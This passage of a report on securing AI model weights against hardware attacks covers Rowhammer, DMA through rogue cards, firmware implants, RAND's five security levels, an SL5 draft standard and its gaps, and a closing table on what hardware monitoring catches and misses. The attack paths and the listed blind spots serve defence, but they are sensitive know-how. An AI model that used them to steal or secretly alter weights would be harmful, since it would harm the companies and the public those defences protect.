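Hardware attacks make sense for an attacker who already controls the hardware. A dishonest data-centre operator can open a server without tricking anyone into revealing a password, and so can a government that can compel the operator to cooperate. RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services run such operations at home.

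Hardware also becomes a more attractive target as other defences improve. If a company lets only a few people use the weights, through software that does not allow copying, stealing one employee's password gains an attacker much less. But the GPUs still have to hold the weights in readable form.

An attacker who wants to steal several generations of a model may prefer altered firmware, because it can survive a reinstall of the operating system. The cost of developing it may not deter a state. RAND notes that governments reuse their tools, so each new operation costs them far less than the first. It cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants".

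Someone who wants to change a model secretly has another reason to use a device, because altering the copy in memory leaves the stored file intact. For a customer who shares a vulnerable workstation GPU with others, a Rowhammer program may be the easiest attack, since it requires no stolen password, insider or visit to the building.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the measures most relevant to hardware attacks.

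| Level | Attackers | Physical access and hardware | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic, widely available measures | Basic, widely available measures |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Office security, tracking of network devices, supplier reviews | Encrypted disks and network traffic |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Guarded or locked data centres, regular sweeps for unauthorized devices, "security-minded hardware sourcing" | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
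| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Logs of all access, no unauthorized devices nearby, audited hardware | Confidential computing "when available", hardware limits on the output rate |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

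The experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. NVIDIA has since released it as a regular product, but the 2026 attacks on AMD and Intel processors show that it cannot be the only barrier. RAND's security levels already allow for such failures by requiring independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

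The experts disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use.

RAND's summary tables for SL3 to SL5 do not name DMA or the IOMMU, but some of the listed measures could cover them. At SL3, for example, a company has to compare its systems frequently with an approved configuration. This would reveal a server in passthrough mode if the approved configuration required address translation, but not if the company had followed NVIDIA's advice for bare-metal servers and approved passthrough.

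### A draft standard for Security Level 5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips.

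**Physical access.** Servers that hold protected models must be kept in a hardened area, entered through a pair of interlocking doors. Inside, "two authorized individuals must be present at all times", and anyone without the highest clearance, including a vendor's technician, needs an escort. These rules would make it harder to install a rogue card but would not stop a card that arrived with altered firmware.

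The company has to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It also has to test a sample of its AI accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that run the models. These tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. An inspection may find an added component, but an X-ray cannot show whether a genuine network card runs altered firmware.

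Thiergart and colleagues propose a form of confidential computing in which the accelerator protects itself even if the host is hostile. The accelerator "prevents memory access from the host to regions containing sensitive data via ...", and the host cannot override this. The weights arrive encrypted and only the accelerator can decrypt them, so a malicious drive or network card on the route would see only encrypted data. No IOMMU setting can provide this protection.

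Current products fall short of this. The draft notes that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the processor's confidential computing, and that vendors exclude physical attacks. BreakFAST and DDRop exploit these weaknesses. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

The draft requires the weights to stay in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network in one building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't set the exact limit. At about 254 kilobits a second, or 32 kilobytes of text a second, one terabyte of weights would take a year to leave. That rate may be enough for a research team but not for a large public service.

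Such a limit cannot stop the theft of a small encryption key, and it does little to protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these ideas.

### What the draft leaves out

Thiergart and colleagues never mention the IOMMU. Their one reference to DMA is about a host trying to read an accelerator's memory. It does not cover a network card trying to read the host's memory or sending a request straight to a GPU through a PCIe switch.

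There are reasonable explanations for this. An operator can turn on an IOMMU without years of planning, and the group intends to combine its draft with other government standards. Also, if only the accelerators held the unencrypted weights and keys, an attacker who used a device to read the host's memory would find less worth stealing. But until such accelerators exist, the host's IOMMU setting still matters because the host handles unencrypted weights or the keys to them.

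The draft's rules for other devices are also limited. It requires AI accelerators to prove their identity and accept only signed firmware, but network cards, drives and BMCs get general supply-chain checks, and other standards govern how they start up. An attacker could therefore look for a weak BMC in a server whose GPU is well protected.

### Government drafts and company policies

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protections and gives basic recommendations. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held that month included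 talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft, so more detailed rules may follow.

Other proposals differ mainly in how quickly they would tighten security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in stages. The paper also calls for government funding to secure hardware supply chains. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

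RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a special-purpose SL5 building that companies could construct with proven technology. The design separates the system into parts and uses one-way data links. Because the software is fixed and connections are limited, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trials, not for general use.

AI companies can ignore most of these proposals, so their own policies matter more day to day. RAND describes two early examples from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which both match safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. Security staff from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that a contributor may not endorse all of it. Their involvement also does not show that either company meets SL5 or uses an IOMMU to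 restrict devices.

### What monitoring could reveal

RAND's SL3 includes automatic detection of unusual activity, and Thiergart and colleagues require repeated attestation and tamper-evident logs. To detect attacks through devices, the operator also has to collect signals from the hardware. The table is based on how the attacks in earlier sections work.

| Signal | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
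|---|---|---|
| Refused IOMMU requests | A device searching memory that the system has not mapped for it | Any access in passthrough mode; reads of permitted pages; false ATS marks; direct transfers through a switch |
| Corrected and uncorrected ECC errors | Rowhammer in progress | Ordinary DMA reads; changes that ECC mistakes for a single error; all changes if ECC is off |
| Changes in the device inventory | A new card, a missing card or an unexpected firmware version | A card that copies a genuine identity; altered firmware that reports the old version; a malicious GPU program |
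| New attestation reports | Unapproved firmware or software that the chip has measured | A takeover after the measurement; a report signed with a stolen key |
| Outgoing network traffic | A large, unexpected transfer | A stolen key; a slow leak; an implant with its own cable or radio |

A memory request that the IOMMU refuses is probably the clearest warning of an attack, because a healthy device should rarely use an address that the system has not given it. Faulty drivers can also cause refusals, so staff need to investigate before they blame an attacker. An empty log is reassuring only if the IOMMU is translating addresses and its reports reach staff.

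ECC errors are harder to interpret because memory also fails naturally. A sudden rise on one GPU while a particular customer's program runs deserves more attention than a few errors spread over months. The operator should respond to such a rise quickly, before hammering makes the error counter unreliable.

Inventory checks work better when staff compare them with the building's access records. If a network card changes during a scheduled repair, staff can check its serial number and authenticate it through SPDM. If it changes when nobody should have opened the server, they have reason to disconnect the machine and inspect it.

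An attacker who takes over the host may erase its logs, so the server has to send them promptly to a separate machine. RAND calls for hardware protection of the monitoring logs at SL4. That helps against an outside hacker or a rogue card. A customer who distrusts the data centre's owner benefits much less, because the owner decides which hardware signals the customer receives.
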